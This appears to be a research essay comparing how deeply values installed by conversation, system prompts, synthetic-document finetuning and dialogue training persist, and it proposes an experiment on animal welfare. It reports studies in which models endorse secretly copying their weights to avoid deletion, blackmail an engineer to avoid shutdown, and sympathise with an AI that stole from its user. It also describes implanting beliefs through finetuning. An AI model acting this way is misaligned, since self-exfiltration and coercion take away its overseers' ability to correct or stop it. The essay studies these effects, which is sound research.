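A model that falsely claims that Kansas voters removed abortion rights can correct the error by returning to the facts of the vote. But if someone persuades a model to give more weight to animal suffering, returning to any earlier view would not correct an error in the same sense, and no web search could settle which view is right.

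Many moral judgements combine a factual belief with a value. Imagine a shopping assistant that chooses between eggs from caged hens and free-range eggs. Let $s$ be its estimate of the extra suffering behind a carton of caged eggs, and $w$ the amount it would spend to prevent one unit of suffering. It buys free-range eggs if their extra cost $c$ satisfies

$$c < w s.$$

As an invented example, if $s = 10$ and $w = \$0.05$, the assistant will pay up to \$0.50 more for free-range eggs. If documents about factory farming convince it that $s = 20$, it will pay up to \$1.00 more. If free-range eggs cost \$2.00 more, it will still buy caged eggs, though it may now describe cages more harshly. A persuader who instead raised $w$ to \$0.25, with $s$ still at 10, would raise the limit to \$2.50, and the assistant would buy free-range eggs without changing any factual belief.

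Researchers can also measure whether a value collapses by tracking the highest extra cost a model will accept. If persuasion raises it from \$0.50 to \$2.50 and a challenge then lowers it to \$1.50, the model has retained half of the shift. This measure doesn't require a correct answer. It works less well for values that are absolute rules, since a model that refuses to lie at any price has no highest cost to measure.

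A model that revises a value after hearing a good objection may be reasoning well, but one that revises it because someone repeats "you are wrong" is deferring. A test should therefore use both kinds of challenge, and apply them both to the new value and to one the model already had, such as honesty. If the model gives up honesty just as easily, the test does not show that the value installed by conversation is unusually shallow.

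*Open Character Training* (2025) compares character traits produced by system prompts, activation steering and training by telling the models not to role-play. This is a poor test of how deeply a model holds a trait, because it may drop a prompted character simply to obey the instruction.

### Implanting facts that bear on a moral question

The egg example may help to explain the results of *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a study presented at ICML 2026. In that study, the fine-tuning on liberal and conservative conversations discussed earlier also affected results on a task measuring gender bias. In a separate experiment, the researchers used SDF to implant information about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. This changed the model's sentiment on closely related questions, but not its answers to loosely related ones or its behaviour in other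 tasks.

The study concludes that training on stated preferences carries over to actions more readily than implanting beliefs as facts does. In the notation above, documents about factory farming would mostly raise $s$, while conversations in which an assistant speaks as a conservative or a liberal may change $w$ directly. But the experiments also differed in subject and format, either of which could explain some of the difference in results.

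Training on stated preferences doesn't always have wide effects either. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) fine-tuned models to choose lettered answers to opinion surveys. Training on one topic improved the match with human answers on almost every other topic, but the models' free-form responses did not noticeably change. The political conversations presumably had wider effects partly because they trained the model to express views in its own prose.

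*Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, a LessWrong post, comes closest to comparing prompting with SDF on a moral question. Its author invented a 2027 report in which a research consortium concludes that the most advanced language models are moral persons, whose interests create genuine claims on the people who deploy them. The author trained Qwen3-32B on 6,903 documents about this report and, separately, put the universe context in the original model's prompt. Both methods produced high scores on Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief depth.

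The author then asked 50 questions about an AI that had stolen bitcoin from its user and complained of doing degrading work without pay. The original model almost never sympathised with the AI. The SDF model sympathised in 38% of its answers, and the prompted model far more often. The author's best guess is that the SDF model needed a cue, such as the year, to connect the question with the report. The prompted model has the report in its context for every question.

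In another test, a second model questioned the SDF model for up to 30 turns in seven staged scenarios. In the scenario about AI welfare, the SDF model called itself a moral person and endorsed secretly copying its own weights to avoid deletion. In five workplace scenarios, including one where it could make unauthorised payments to another AI, it behaved much like the original model. Faulty tool calls made the remaining scenario hard to interpret.

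The SDF model also wavered when the questioner doubted that the consortium existed, sometimes admitting that it had made the consortium up and then insisting again that it was real. The author did not test the prompted model in these scenarios, so they don't show which model would have maintained its claim longer. The implanted claim was also about what a report had concluded, and a model, like a person, can accept that experts reached a conclusion without agreeing with it.

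### Training on documents that describe values

Documents can also describe a value directly, as Anthropic's documents based on Claude's constitution do. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour through training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested one part of this training on experimental models, using a fictional situation where an AI could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. SDF on documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

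They also converted the documents into chats about the assistant's values and trained separate models on the chats. The models trained on documents did better on tests of whether they knew the constitution, but their advantage was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The evidence conflicts, since *From Style to Facts* reports that Gemini 1.5 models gained more generalizable knowledge from question-and-answer data than from articles.

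Training on another kind of chat had a large effect on behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which the assistant gives careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour about as much as a dataset 28 times larger, in which the AI itself faced dilemmas like those in the test. This fits the finding that training on stated values can affect actions, at least when the training text includes good reasons for them.

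After the document training, the model still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. It had learned about a character called Claude without fully treating that character's values as its own. *Propositional alignment*, another LessWrong post, raises the question of how believing that one wants something relates to wanting it. It suggests that in people the belief mostly follows from the desire, although a belief held for long enough can slowly change the desire. It is unknown whether this is true of language models, so a model that firmly believes "I dislike lying" might still lie.

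Other experiments show how easily later training can undo values learned from documents. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to show compassion for animals, using either documents or question-answer pairs. They scored the models on a 26-question test.

| Training on animal compassion | Score at first (%) | Score after 5,000 unrelated examples (%) |
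|---|---|---|
| Documents | 76.8 | 52.2 |
| Questions and answers | 40.4 | 51.7 |

The documents contained about 27 times as many tokens on the subject, so the initial gap is weak evidence about the effect of format. Later training that had nothing to do with animals removed almost all of the gap. It also raised the other model's score, which suggests that scores on the test depend partly on the style of the answers.

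In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about AIs that assign crews according to a charter, regardless of cost. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. In tests where the two differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew reduced this to 13%.

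Both versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally when asked about it in ordinary chat, so a test of stated values would have missed the change. The change appeared when the price varied. As the charter's crew became more expensive, the version without the conflicting examples kept choosing it, while the other version chose it less and less often.

Baines and colleagues also cite work by Korbak and others at OpenAI, who found that the effects of this type of document training tend to disappear when a model later learns reasoning. By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning. That training targeted harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, whereas the 164 examples contradicted the charter. Whether a value learned from documents lasts may therefore depend on whether later training supports it.

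These experiments tested values with further training rather than with argument, so they don't show how well such values would survive a critic. But they show that training a value into the weights doesn't guarantee that it will last or govern what the model does. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, also suspect that what a model learns from fine-tuning on a narrow subject is more fragile than what it learns from conventional training. SDF is therefore a questionable standard for a deeply held value, even if it is a reasonable one for a plausible fact.

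### The case against a ceiling

Some of the largest measured changes in models' moral views have come from conversation. In Geng and colleagues' debates, for example, GPT-5 changed its stated view more than half the time. Context can also override training. A single search result led Slocum and colleagues' original model to abandon true facts, and prompting changed Qwen's sympathies on AI personhood more than SDF on 23 million tokens did. These results make it seem odd to call context the weaker way to change a model.

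A defender of the ceiling can reply that these results all concern how far a model moves. A model that one persuader easily wins over may be just as easy for the next to win back. Geng and colleagues did not test whether arguing against the models' new positions would reverse them.

Search results are a less natural comparison for values than for facts, because a model has good reason to defer to a reliable source about how people voted but less reason to defer to one about how much animals matter. A search could still return an ethics committee's opinion, and a model might treat that as settling the question, but nobody seems to have tested this.

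The replies successfully defend the idea that resistance may have a limit, but they leave no good reason to expect a low limit on how far conversation can move a model's answers and actions. The second limit matters more for some risks, because an assistant that can send emails or make payments could act on a new view within minutes, before anyone has challenged it.

### An experiment on one value

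Researchers could compare the routes by installing the same value in four ways. A suitable value would be the weight a shopping assistant gives to farmed animals, because many models probably have no strong view on it and its effect on purchases is easy to measure. Researchers would need an open-weight model and the same arguments for all four.

- In the dialogue condition, a second model argues for the value over ten rounds, and the transcript stays in the context.
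- In the prompt condition, a system prompt presents the same arguments.
- In the SDF condition, the model trains on documents that make the arguments and describe people and AIs who act on them.
- In the dialogue-training condition, the model trains on many transcripts from the first condition, then answers with an empty context.

The researchers would adjust the length of the dialogue, the strength of the prompt and the amount of training until each method raised the acceptable extra cost by the same amount, say from \$0.50 to \$2.50. A yes-or-no question would match the methods poorly, since nearly identical answers can hide large differences in log odds. The researchers should also retest the matched models on new questions, because a run may hit the target exactly partly by luck.

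A new speaker would then raise the same objections with each model, some of them reasoned and others mere repetition. The objections should not mention prompts or training, because a model could take that as an order to ignore its instructions. The researchers would also challenge the unmodified model in the same way, and challenge each model on a value it already had.

Training on dialogues needs a further control. In every transcript the listener ends up agreeing, so the model might learn to give in to whoever is arguing. It would then adopt the new value and drop it at the first objection. Training another model on dialogues about an unrelated value would show how much of this effect comes from learning to give in.

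The tasks should range from buying eggs to planning menus and advising a farmer. They should also cover values that nobody meant to change, because fine-tuning can have unexpected side effects. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained models to prefer either coastal or Southern sports teams, and both models' political views moved away from the original model's, mostly in similar directions. According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), models fine-tuned on pseudoscience about food also became more credulous about subjects as distant as hiring and pet care. The questionnaire Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) used in *Survey-to-Behavior* to profile models on 20 human values could help detect such changes.

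To look for lasting effects, the researchers could fine-tune the two trained models on several thousand unrelated examples and repeat the tests.

The table shows what the main patterns after the challenges would mean, where a value "holds" if the model keeps most of the shift.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The value holds in both trained models and in neither context condition | The ceiling on resistance extends from facts to values |
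| It holds in every condition except the system prompt | The earlier fragility came from system prompts, not from context in general |
| It holds only after SDF | Documents install values more deeply than dialogue, and a change to the weights is not enough by itself |
| It holds only after training on dialogues | Stated preferences install values more deeply than documents do |
| It holds in no condition, but the model's existing value holds | None of the four methods matches the depth of the model's original values |
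| Neither the new value nor the existing one holds | The model yields too easily for the test to compare the methods |
| It holds in every condition | This value shows no ceiling on resistance, and the routes differ mainly in how long the change lasts |

After the challenge, the model might keep praising free-range eggs but go back to buying the cheapest ones. The challenge would then have left the model's stated value intact but removed that value's effect on its behavior, much as the conflicting examples did to the charter.

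Probes could help to interpret such a split. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues distinguish neurons that affect a model's stance on many political topics from neurons specific to one. A similar analysis could show whether each method had changed a general concern for animals or only the model's opinions about eggs. Researchers would have to train the probe on text that argues both for and against the value, so that the probe doesn't just detect the arguments in the context.
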